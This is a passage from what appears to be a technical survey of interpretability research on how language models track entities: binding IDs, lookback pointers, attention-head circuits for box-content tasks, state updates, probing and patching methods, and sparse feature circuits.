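The vector $f_E(e)$ represents the entity $e$, and $b_E(k)$ is the entity's version of tag $k$. The second equation represents the attribute $a$ in the same way. The entity's and attribute's versions of a tag can be different vectors, as long as the model matches them.

Most of the tests used LLaMA-30B and prompts with two entity-attribute pairs. In one test, the researchers replaced the activations at a country's token with those from a prompt about other people and countries. They kept the description's other activations fixed so that the change could not spread. The model linked the new country to the original person, as it should if the new activations contain only a country and a tag.

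The researchers also tested whether the tag is just the token's position in the text. LLaMA uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which supply positions inside each attention layer instead of adding them to the residual stream, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without changing its activations. When they swapped the apparent positions of the two people or the two countries, the answers barely changed. Countries moved later in the text became slightly more likely as answers, regardless of which person the question was about.

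The most direct test swapped the two countries' tags. Subtracting the first country's activations from the second's and averaging over many prompts removes the effect of particular countries, leaving $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding this vector to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the originally correct answer.

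| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The intervention reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the model was consistently choosing the other person's country. If the intervention had only damaged the activations, accuracy should have dropped to about one half, since the score compares two countries. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the right answers, as the hypothesis predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

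Tags also transferred between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which left accuracy near chance (0.33), and then added tags estimated on another task. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71. Tags from prompts that list all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, close to the 0.88 from the task's own tags. A binding ID therefore does more than mark words in the same sentence. Linear combinations of tags also worked if the two pairs' tags were far enough apart. When they were close together, the model confused the pairs, which suggests that long lists could be a problem.

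The researchers found one exception, in a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model doing a multiple-choice task that lists the options before the question. They took activations from the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it, in a prompt that gave this option a different letter. Inserting these activations alone changed the answer almost completely. The option was in the same place in both prompts, so its tag should have been the same, and the activations must have contained the letter itself. The researchers call this direct binding.

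### Four groups of attention heads

These experiments show what the activations contain, but not which components use that information. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for those components in LLaMA-7B, using the box task with no operations. The descriptions have the form "The apple is in Box F" and the query "Box F contains the", so the model can't answer by finding the query's exact wording earlier in the text.

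They traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching on 300 prompts. The replacement activations came from prompts that had random boxes, objects and queries, and the score for a path was the relative change in the probability of the right object,

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}.$$

A drop from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, scores −0.25. The researchers kept the heads with the most negative direct effects on the output, then those with the most negative effects on these heads, and so on. This produced four groups, listed here in the order in which information passes through them:

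1. Structure Readers work at the earlier mention of the queried box and collect information from its clause.
2. Position Detectors work at the box's label in the query and read what the Structure Readers wrote.
3. Position Transmitters work at the final token and copy the information there from the query's label.
4. Value Fetchers also work at the final token. They use this information to choose where to attend, and copy the object from its own token.

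The researchers tested what information each group of heads carries by patching heads between prompts with different contents. In one example, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The alternate prompt puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and asks about Box C, the third box. If a set of heads carries the position of the correct object, patching them from the alternate prompt into the original should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the original prompt. Separate tests looked for heads that carry the queried label or the object itself.

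About 70% of the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters carried the object's position, and all the Value Fetchers carried the object. The Structure Readers did not respond clearly to any of the tests, so their name is based only on where they attend.

The search returned 90 heads, and removing those that contributed less than 1% to performance left 72. To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with their means, kept every MLP, and divided the circuit's accuracy by the full model's. They repeated this with the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B.

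| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored almost zero, so the remaining MLPs do not explain the result. But a faithfulness of 1.00 only means that the circuit and the full model have equal accuracy. They could still succeed on different prompts.

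A circuit can also be highly faithful but incomplete. The original 72-head circuit recovers almost 90% of the accuracy of Goat and FLoat, but separate searches of the two models found circuits of 175 heads that included almost all of those 72.

To find out why arithmetic training had improved entity tracking, Prakash and colleagues ran the same prompt through LLaMA and the fine-tuned model, then copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into LLaMA. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs alone raised LLaMA's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level, and copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also improved it greatly. The fine-tuned models seem to use a stronger version of the same mechanism. Tang and colleagues found related groups of heads when objects enter boxes, and *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports them when objects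 change places.

### Addresses and pointers

The Value Fetchers use the object's position to find the object. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general pattern of this kind, called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a signal. One copy, the address, is at an earlier token, together with the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, is at a later token, where an attention head matches it to the address and copies the payload forward.

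This arrangement suits a model that reads from left to right, because it reads the story before it sees the question. By storing information at labelled locations, the model avoids having to prepare an answer to every possible question.

The researchers studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct with short stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The researchers asked the model what Carla believes the cup contains. The signals in these lookbacks are ordering IDs, a term from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) for binding IDs that encode the order of mention. Carla, the cup and the coffee each have the ordering ID "second" because they are the second character, container and drink mentioned.

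The model answers with two lookbacks in a row. In the binding lookback, the token "coffee" holds the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup as its address, and its own ordering ID, "second drink", as the payload. Matching pointers from the question bring this payload to the final token. In the answer lookback, the payload serves as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

A counterfactual story can show whether the final token's activation contains a pointer to the drink or the drink's name. It reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so that Carla now comes first and has tea. The researchers copied the final token's activation from this story into the model's run on the original. If the activation contains the retrieved word, the model should answer "tea". If it contains the pointer "first drink", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original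 story, which is wrong for both stories. They tested each layer on 80 cases. Patching at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while patching after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56.

Because the same signal exists in two places, changing only one copy may have no effect. In another experiment, the story states whether one character can see the other's actions. Replacing the activations of that sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. At layers 24 to 31, only replacing both changed the answer. Prakash and colleagues explain that replacing just one leaves an address and a pointer that don't match.

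*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also found little sign of a stored binding in prompts where two entities each had colours. A classifier applied at an entity's token could read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. This advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The model seems to read the binding from its source when the question requires it, as in a lookback.

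### Jam, ale or pie

Most of the evidence for ordering IDs came from prompts with two or three pairs. In longer lists, position explained the models' answers less well. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, therefore tested three signals that the final token might use to find an answer:

- The positional signal indicates which clause contains the answer, such as "the fourth clause".
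- The lexical signal indicates the word that the question asks about, such as "Tim", and leads to whatever the text links to that word.
- The reflexive signal points directly to the answer's own token, such as "the token *tea*".

In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. All three signals lead to "tea", so the right answer doesn't show which one the model used.

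The counterfactual prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, then asks what Ann loves. The correct answer is now "pie", which appears in the second clause. The researchers copied the final token's activation from this prompt into the run on the original prompt. Each signal then predicts a different answer.

| Signal that determines the answer | What it carries from the counterfactual | Answer in the original prompt |
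|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The name Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None, so the patch has no effect | Nothing | tea |

The reflexive signal solves a problem with word order. To answer "Who loves tea?" with a lexical lookback, the model would need "tea" as an address at the token "Tim". But "Tim" comes first, and attention can't bring information back from later tokens. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the token "tea". When "tea" appears in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and uses it to find "Tim".

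In the table, "pie" is also the counterfactual's correct answer, so the patch might have copied the answer instead of a pointer to it. To check, the researchers used counterfactuals whose answers do not occur in the original prompt, such as one in which Ann loves cod. A pointer to "cod" would have no token to match, while a copied answer would still produce "cod". Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model give the counterfactual's answer, but patching one layer later did. The activation at the earlier layer must therefore have held a pointer, and the later result rules out a general tendency to suppress words missing from the text.

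### Twenty groups of entities

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these tests on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten. The lists had up to 20 groups of entities. In most tests a group had three items, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument.

With 20 groups, the positional signal largely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it indicated a group in the middle. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the indicated position, so the signal was still present in the middle but imprecise. Similarly, linear probes easily distinguished the first and last groups, but the activations for middle groups overlapped, and they overlapped more as the list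 grew longer.

The lexical and reflexive signals had more influence in the middle. The reflexive signal was stronger when the question asked for the first item in a group, the lexical signal was stronger when it asked for the last, and both contributed when it asked for the middle item. One would expect this if the model uses reflexive pointers where word order prevents a lexical lookback.

To describe how the signals combine, the researchers built a causal model that gives each group $i$ the score

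$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one group, by an amount that depends on that group's position. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

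They fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers on the music task. They averaged the probabilities from 150 interventions for each of the $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, then used 70% of the combinations for fitting. The table shows the similarity between predicted and measured probabilities on held-out combinations, where 1 is a perfect match. The columns show which item the question asked for.

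| Causal model | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional signal only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional signal only, as one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
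| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper reports 95% agreement, compared with 44% for the earlier view that position alone determines the answer. This comparison somewhat understates how well position predicts the answer, because the exact version puts all its probability on one group and scores badly whenever the model's answer comes from a neighbouring group. The bell curve alone does much better, but still worse than the combination.

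The 95% measures agreement between average probabilities among only the 20 possible answers, not the share of answers that the causal model predicts correctly. Fits to another task and to a Qwen model scored between 0.92 and 0.95. The formula adds the three signals, although the experiments showed some interaction between them. For example, the lexical signal was stronger when it indicated a group near the one indicated by the positional signal, and weaker when it indicated a group near the one indicated by the reflexive signal.

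### What changes the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences between the groups. The pattern stayed much the same at first, but the lexical signal weakened as the text grew. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. Padding shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list changed the pattern only slightly, so the number of groups mattered separately from length.

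The nine models all apply RoPE at every layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, extended the test to 22 models, including nine that vary how they encode position from layer to layer. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in the other nine. It ranged from 0.28 for a small Gemma 4 model to 1.85 for Qwen2.5 72B.

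The gap between the two kinds of model is narrow, and they differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of position encoding, Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that other researchers had trained in the same way with different encodings. One used RoPE throughout. Another used it only in layers where tokens attend just to nearby text, and gave the remaining layers no explicit position information. The ratio was 0.30 in the first model and 0.14 in the second. The accuracy of a probe for the ordering ID also fell from 94.8% to 82.7%, while that of a probe for the paired object stayed at about 99%. Position encoding thus affects which signals a model uses, but it isn't the only influence, because even the small model with full RoPE gave mostly lexical answers on this task.

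The different mixtures affect retrieval. The second model was much better at retrieving several values at once. But when it had to pick one key from four that shared two of their four words, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the model with full RoPE.

### One link, several signals

Earlier experiments correctly showed that models use position in short lists. Carla has coffee in the original story, so a lexical signal for her would have kept the answer as "coffee". The model answered "beer", so the positional signal must have been stronger. This result doesn't show that the positional signal is enough for longer lists.

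The tests of the four-group circuit left more room for error because they could detect heads that carry an object's position, a box's label or the object itself, but not a reflexive pointer. In the example with the document, pot and cross, a pointer to "computer" has nothing to match, because the original prompt contains no computer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the matching word in this way, their patched model relied on position alone. The box prompts also mention each object before its box and ask for the object, and reflexive signals are strongest in this order. The circuit may therefore carry reflexive pointers that the tests could not detect.

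The three signals (the fourth clause, the name Tim and a pointer to "tea") are different features, so a dictionary with a separate latent for each would be accurate, and these latents would not be duplicates. But in ordinary prompts all three signals support the same answer, so switching off one of the latents could mislead researchers just as switching off a duplicate can.

The same signal can also be available from more than one token. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the final token of Gemma 2 2B from attending to the entity named in the question, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention only to the token after the entity lowered accuracy by one percentage point, but blocking both lowered it to 8%. The token after the entity seems to hold a partial copy of the signal, which the model can use when it can't attend to the entity.

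However, some copies cannot replace the original. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied lists of characters in Qwen3-32B. If a list describes Alice as tall and then describes Bob, a probe can read Alice's trait from the tokens describing either character. The model encodes the trait along nearly unrelated directions in the two places, so comparing the directions would not show that they carry the same information.

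Bogdan and Lindsey then patched each location. When the prompt called for the name of the tall character, patching Alice's tokens changed the answer, while patching Bob's had almost no effect. But when the question was who came after Alice, changing the information about her at Bob's tokens changed the answer. If they had tested only the first question, the copy at Bob's tokens would have looked like information that the model stores but never uses.

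## How language models handle changes to an entity's state

When a sentence moves an object to another box, a language model could either update a stored record of every box's contents as it reads, or keep the original bindings and combine them with the changes only when it reaches the question. Most of the evidence from pretrained language models favours the second account, but some of it relies on probes failing to find an updated record, which may not mean that the model lacks one.

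### What the behavioural tests established

Kim and Schuster grouped answers by how many operations had affected the queried box, because a model can answer correctly about an untouched box by copying the initial description. Their baseline randomly chose up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clauses as the box. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline, and it still listed the exact contents in more than 25% of cases after seven operations.

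GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback as well as code, but a version without the feedback also outperformed the GPT-3 models, which suggested that code was responsible. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this with pairs of open models in which the second was the first plus more training on code. The additional code clearly helped a DeepSeek model and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but it made little difference to the smallest Llama 2 or to Gemma. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain, though some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets.

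Arithmetic training helped LLaMA-7B retrieve the contents of unchanging boxes, but it did not clearly make the model better at handling changes. On the full task, Kim and colleagues found that the arithmetic-trained model answered correctly for 5.9% of the boxes that an operation had affected, compared with 4.3% for the original model, and neither beat the random baseline.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) disputes that tracking needs billions of parameters and specialised code training. The study used short stories about people tidying a room and compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations, one with the object in its current place and one with it somewhere else. Pythia with 410 million parameters did about as well as people, who chose the right continuation 79.3% of the time. Its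 training data included some code, so the result doesn't show that models can learn to track entities without code. The test is also easier than the box task, because guessing scores 50% and, in the paper's example stories, the answer is always the last place mentioned with the object, so a model could succeed by finding the latest mention.

Later models do better on the boxes too. Tang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B two worked examples, and its accuracy was 91.5% after one operation on the queried box and 55.3% after seven. Written reasoning helps further. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested how long a history of swaps among four objects a model could follow. Of 13 models that can answer with or without reasoning, 12 could follow longer histories with it, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. The mechanisms described below apply to answers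 given without written reasoning.

### Keeping a record or waiting for the question

If a model revises a complete record as it reads, the activation at the end of the prompt should contain the location of every object, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record at the final token of prompts ending in "Box 1 contains the". They trained three sets of linear probes on CodeLlama-13B, each with one probe for each of the 100 possible objects:

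- Global probes choose among eight answers: one of the seven boxes, or nowhere.
- Local probes decide whether the object is in the queried box.
- Mention probes decide whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy (guessing gives about 0.12) at every layer, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. The mention probes were also accurate, so the final token contains some information about the whole text, but not in a form that sorts objects by box. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

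The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 arises partly because the two tasks differ in difficulty. With objects spread evenly over seven boxes, a local probe that always answered "absent" would score about $6/7 \approx 0.86$. Tang and colleagues therefore also report that the local probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and that 57% of their "present" answers were correct. The probes have real but far from perfect information about the box.

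The global result is still what one would expect from a model that knows only about the queried box. Suppose a probe gets that box's objects right and guesses among the other six boxes for the rest. Its accuracy would be

$$\frac{1}{7} + \frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{6} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29.$$

The researchers used similar probes to test whether the model instead stores each box's current contents at the sentence that last changed it, then looks them up. In CodeLlama, probes on the box number in each operation found only 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of their "present" answers were correct. At the box number in the query, the figures were 36% and 9%. The contents became much easier to read only at the very end of the prompt.

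Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel once it knows which box the question is about. The remaining alternative is that the final token works through the operations one after another, layer by layer. The box's earlier contents should then be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but both were most readable in about the same layers, with lower accuracy for the earlier contents.

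### Putting an object into a box

Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, and a later sentence puts a watch into it. Tang and colleagues used path patching to search CodeLlama for the heads that support "peach" and, separately, for those that support "watch". Both searches found four groups like those of the circuit for unchanging boxes. They compared each pair of groups by the overlap coefficient

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)},$$

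which is the share of the smaller group's heads that also belong to the larger one. The two groups at the final token, the Position Transmitters and Value Fetchers, overlapped noticeably between the circuits. The earlier groups, the Structure Readers and Position Detectors, had few heads in common.

Different heads can perform the same function, so the researchers also exchanged groups of heads. They took the circuit for "peach", replaced one of its groups with the corresponding group from the circuit for "watch", and set all heads outside the resulting circuit to their average outputs. If "peach" still ranked among the two most likely next words, the new group could perform the old one's function. Exchanging the Structure Readers preserved accuracy best, even though the two circuits' Structure Readers shared few heads and acted at different positions in the text. In Gemma 2 2B, every group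 except the Position Detectors was a good substitute for its counterpart.

At the final token, the two circuits also use the same directions. Tang and colleagues selected the parts of the activation that transmit the position of the object from the initial description. Patching only those parts transmitted the position of the added object just as well, and the reverse was also true. The early stages for "peach" and "watch" use largely separate heads, but comparing the heads by function shows that the model applies one procedure to two sentences.

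These circuits explain how each object becomes a candidate answer, but not how the model lists both. The first object CodeLlama named was correct in 91% of the prompts, but its full answer was correct in only 19%, because it usually named the peach or the watch and then stopped. The patching experiments used only prompts where the first object was correct.

### A tag that removes an object everywhere

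Removal is harder to study because a correct answer leaves something out. Tang and colleagues compared an object's logit with and without a sentence that removed the object. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, perhaps because it helped the model recognise the task, but it raised the removed object's logit less. The removed object therefore fell in the ranking. It also fell, but less, when the sentence removed it from a box the question wasn't about.

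To find the signal behind this, the researchers trained probes to classify each pairing of an object and a box as never present, present or removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2", and were more accurate at "2". The researchers then erased the directions that the probes used, one layer at a time. Erasing them at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again while still naming the box's other contents. Erasing them at "2" did not bring the jar back, even when done across many layers. Reversing the removal signal or strengthening the signal for "present" did not bring it back either.

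Word order may explain why the effective tag is not specific to a box. The model processes "jar" before it reaches the box's name in the sentence, so a tag written at "jar" can't include that box. The probe can still predict the box from the initial description. A prompt that names the box before the object would test this explanation.

In the original box task, suppressing an object everywhere does no harm, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues devised three kinds of prompt where it should cause mistakes, and wrote 300 of each:

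- The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
- Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
- The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. The question is about Box 0.

The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer. "Repaired" is the share of these failures in which erasing the tag at the best single layer restored the object to the answer.

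| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B: missing | Repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: missing | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The two pills are the clearest test. The hat prompt contains an impossible instruction, and a reader might reasonably conclude that the hat is gone. When the peach is put back, the model must also track the order of the two operations, and erasing a tag can't fix a failure to do that. Llama's 50% in that row is based on only about three failures.

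Predicting new mistakes is stronger evidence for the tag than the probes alone, but the account of removal is incomplete. Suppression was stronger when the removal concerned the queried box, so there is probably also a box-specific mechanism. The researchers also could not determine how later heads read the tag. When they tested whether the removal sentence passes on an object's position, as the put circuit does, patching gave the predicted answer in only about 15% of cases. The shortcut probably does not come from code training, because Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B showed it too.

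A move combines removing an object from one box with adding it to another. Erasing the tag at the object's token undoes the removal, and erasing the "present" signal at the new box's number undoes the addition.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg studied how two Gemma and two Llama models handle swaps. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next come an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R and a question about what Box R contains. The instruction names no objects, so the model can't find the sock by looking for the latest sentence that mentions it with Box R.

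If the model revised its record at the swap, the activation at the end of the swap sentence might contain the new contents of all three boxes. To test this, Oh and Demberg copied that activation from a prompt with a different arrangement and asked about each box in turn. The patch had a limited effect, and only on the box that the original question was about. Patching the activation at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, on all three boxes. They conclude that the model carries information about the swap forward but applies it only when retrieving the answer. In their account, the swap changes which binding ID the model searches for, and the model then retrieves the sock from its original place in the text. Tests with five boxes and an irrelevant second swap gave similar results.

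They then used path patching to search for the responsible heads. In Gemma 2 9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads had an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of the same size. An answer counts as correct if the right object has the highest logit among the candidates. The right object's average margin was much smaller in the circuit, at 2.76 compared with 8.87 in the full model. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of 40 of the 1,024 heads had an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the full model.

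Oh and Demberg call 17 of Gemma's 38 heads dereferencers. To test whether these heads select a place in the text, they used a second prompt that lists Box S before Box R, so that after the swap the answer comes from the first clause instead of the second. They copied the dereferencers' attention patterns at the final colon from this prompt into the original run. If the heads select a place, the model should now favour the rabbit, which is in the original's first clause. The rabbit's logit rose by 6.79. In a control where only the objects differed between the prompts, the logit of the other prompt's object, an egg, rose by only 0.26. This control is weak because an attention pattern determines where a head reads and can't itself bring in a word that the original text lacks, so the evidence that the heads act as pointers comes from the rabbit's increase.

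### How Gemma and Llama differ

An attention head's focus depends on how well a query vector from the current position matches a key vector from each earlier one. Oh and Demberg tested whether the dereferencers match binding IDs in this comparison by shifting the ID in the query, in the keys, or in both. If they do, changing one side should redirect attention to another pair's tokens, while changing both should leave attention where it was because the IDs match again. The table shows the change in the log ratio of attention to the other pair's tokens over attention to the original pair's. "Random" is a random shift of the same size.

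| Model | Random | Query | Keys | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as the matching account predicts. In the Llama models, shifting the keys redirects attention, but shifting the query neither redirects it nor cancels the effect of shifting the keys. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models share a strategy but implement it differently. The evidence for a consistent difference between the two families is weaker than this conclusion implies, because the effects in the larger Gemma model are only about a tenth as large as in the smaller one. The method also assumes that binding IDs lie along straight directions, so it would miss them if Llama's queries encode them in another way.

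### Models that combine changes as they read

Transformers can learn to combine changes before any question arrives. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that track sequences of permutations, which are reorderings of a fixed set of items. Some learned what the paper calls an associative algorithm. Let $a_t$ be the permutation at step $t$. At layer $l$, the token for that step represents the product of the latest $2^l$ permutations:

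$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t .$$

One layer combines neighbouring pairs of changes, the next combines two pairs into a group of four, and so on. Twelve changes therefore need about four such layers. This associative method works because $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* points out that the intermediate results are maps from an initial state to a later one rather than states, so the model isn't tracking the state one step at a time. Other models first used the permutation's parity (whether it amounts to an odd or even number of swaps) to rule out some answers. Models that used only the associative method tended to generalise better.

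The layer-by-layer test on the boxes would not detect the associative algorithm. Tang and colleagues looked for the box's earlier contents at the final token, but under this algorithm that token represents growing groups of recent changes and never the earlier states. Their failed global probes are stronger evidence against the algorithm, since a model that had combined all the changes should represent where everything is.

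They suspect that the difference arises because their operations name the objects, so a model can find candidates in the text without tracking what the box contained before. Kim and Schuster had also tried an operation that moves "the contents" of one box to another without naming them, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly towards the random baseline as operations accumulated. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern in written answers, where models tried to separate each entity's updates and solve them out of sequence. Models that did poorly handled numerical displacements more coherently than swaps. Displacements of one entity can be added up on their own, whereas the effect of a swap depends on where the other entity is.

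The best evidence that a pretrained model updates an entity's state as it reads comes from Dai and Fan. They used pairs of two-swap histories that differed only in the first swap. They replaced the activations at the second swap, from layer 8 upwards, with those from the other history and left the text unchanged. Gemma 4 26B gave the locations from the other history in 28–59% of questions, depending on the setting, compared with 13–39% after a sham edit. It still reported the first swap correctly in all 48 histories. The activations at the second swap must therefore have contained some of the first swap's effect. This is one model with a high sham rate, but a model that only collected the swaps at question time should not have responded to the replaced activations. When the model could reason in writing, it reread the history and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

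### Readable, used or merely missed

A probe shows what a particular kind of classifier can extract from a particular place in a model, but the model may not use that information there, as the removal signal at the box number shows. Dai and Fan found another example when they asked six open models to count identical items. A linear probe could read the count at the prompt's final token, where it was easiest to apply, but changing the activation along the probe's direction there almost never changed the answer. In three of the models, shifting the count at all the items' tokens in the middle layers did change the answer.

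A failed probe is harder to interpret. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to read the location of every object after each sentence of simple stories, using one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe was 42.0% accurate. A more elaborate decoder, using the same activations, reached 98.1%. It predicted where each person was and who held each object, allowing both to change from sentence to sentence, and then applied a rule that places a held object with its holder and leaves any other object where it was.

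The linear probe alone might have suggested that the locations were missing. But the decoder's 98.1% accuracy doesn't show that the model had computed them, because the decoder itself carries facts forward and combines them. When Liu kept the rule about holders but made the decoder read each sentence's activation separately, accuracy fell to 46.2%. The activations seem to record what each sentence changes, while the decoder tracks the resulting state. This is compatible with a model that computes locations only when it reaches the question, though a record spread over many tokens would look similar.

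The same possibility weakens the evidence that models do not update their record of the boxes. Tang and colleagues' global probes were linear and read only one token. Oh and Demberg's patch covered only the full stop after the swap, so a record stored partly at other tokens would have survived it. Dai and Fan replaced the activations across the whole last operation, which may be why they found an effect, although their model and the number of swaps also differed. Applying their wider patch to the single-swap prompts would show whether patch width explains the disagreement.

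## Grouping split features and finding backup components in circuits

The entity-tracking circuits described so far consist of attention heads, but researchers also build circuits out of latents. When they do, splitting an important latent can leave every piece below the search's cut-off, as the base64 example suggested.

Suppose a circuit search keeps every latent whose average effect on the answer is at least 0.10. A latent with an average effect of 0.24 passes. In a wider dictionary, that latent is split into three, each firing on a different third of the prompts. Each still has an effect of 0.24 when it fires, but its average over all prompts is 0.08, so the search drops all three. A diagram for a single prompt would still include the one that fires there. Three duplicates that fire together at a third of the original strength would also be left out of that diagram, because each has an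 effect of only about 0.08 on every prompt.

Lowering the cut-off to 0.08 would bring back the three latents, along with every unrelated latent with an effect of that size. Combining the effects of related latents before applying the cut-off would be better, but this requires knowing which latents are related.

### Circuits built from latents

Marks and colleagues (2024) introduced sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are latents from dictionaries for different layers. According to *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, the method first uses attribution patching to estimate each latent's effect on the model's prediction and keeps the most important latents. It then estimates their effects on one another in the same way and keeps the strong connections.

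*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which describe a model's computation on a single prompt. They rely on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so they can stand in for the MLP. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each active latent and input token on every other latent and on the output logits. It also adds error nodes for what the transcoders fail to reproduce.

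These graphs hold attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt, so they can show what information a head moved but not why it attended to one token instead of another. This is a serious gap for entity tracking, because binding signals determine where heads attend.

### Supernodes made by hand

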